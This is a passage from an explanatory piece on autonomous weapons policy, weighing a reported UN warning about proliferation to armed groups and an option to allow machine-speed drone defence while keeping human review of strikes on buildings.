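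Campaigners reply that weapons spread. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the Geneva conference that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A ban could make such weapons scarcer and harder to buy, though it would not stop a determined government. This argument is weaker for a country whose enemy already has such weapons.

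Competition gives a government a reason to speed up attacks in which seconds matter, but not strikes on buildings that will still be there tomorrow. A state worried about rivals could let its drones defend themselves against other drones at machine speed, within a fixed area and for a few minutes at a time, and still require its analysts to spend an hour reviewing a strike on a house.
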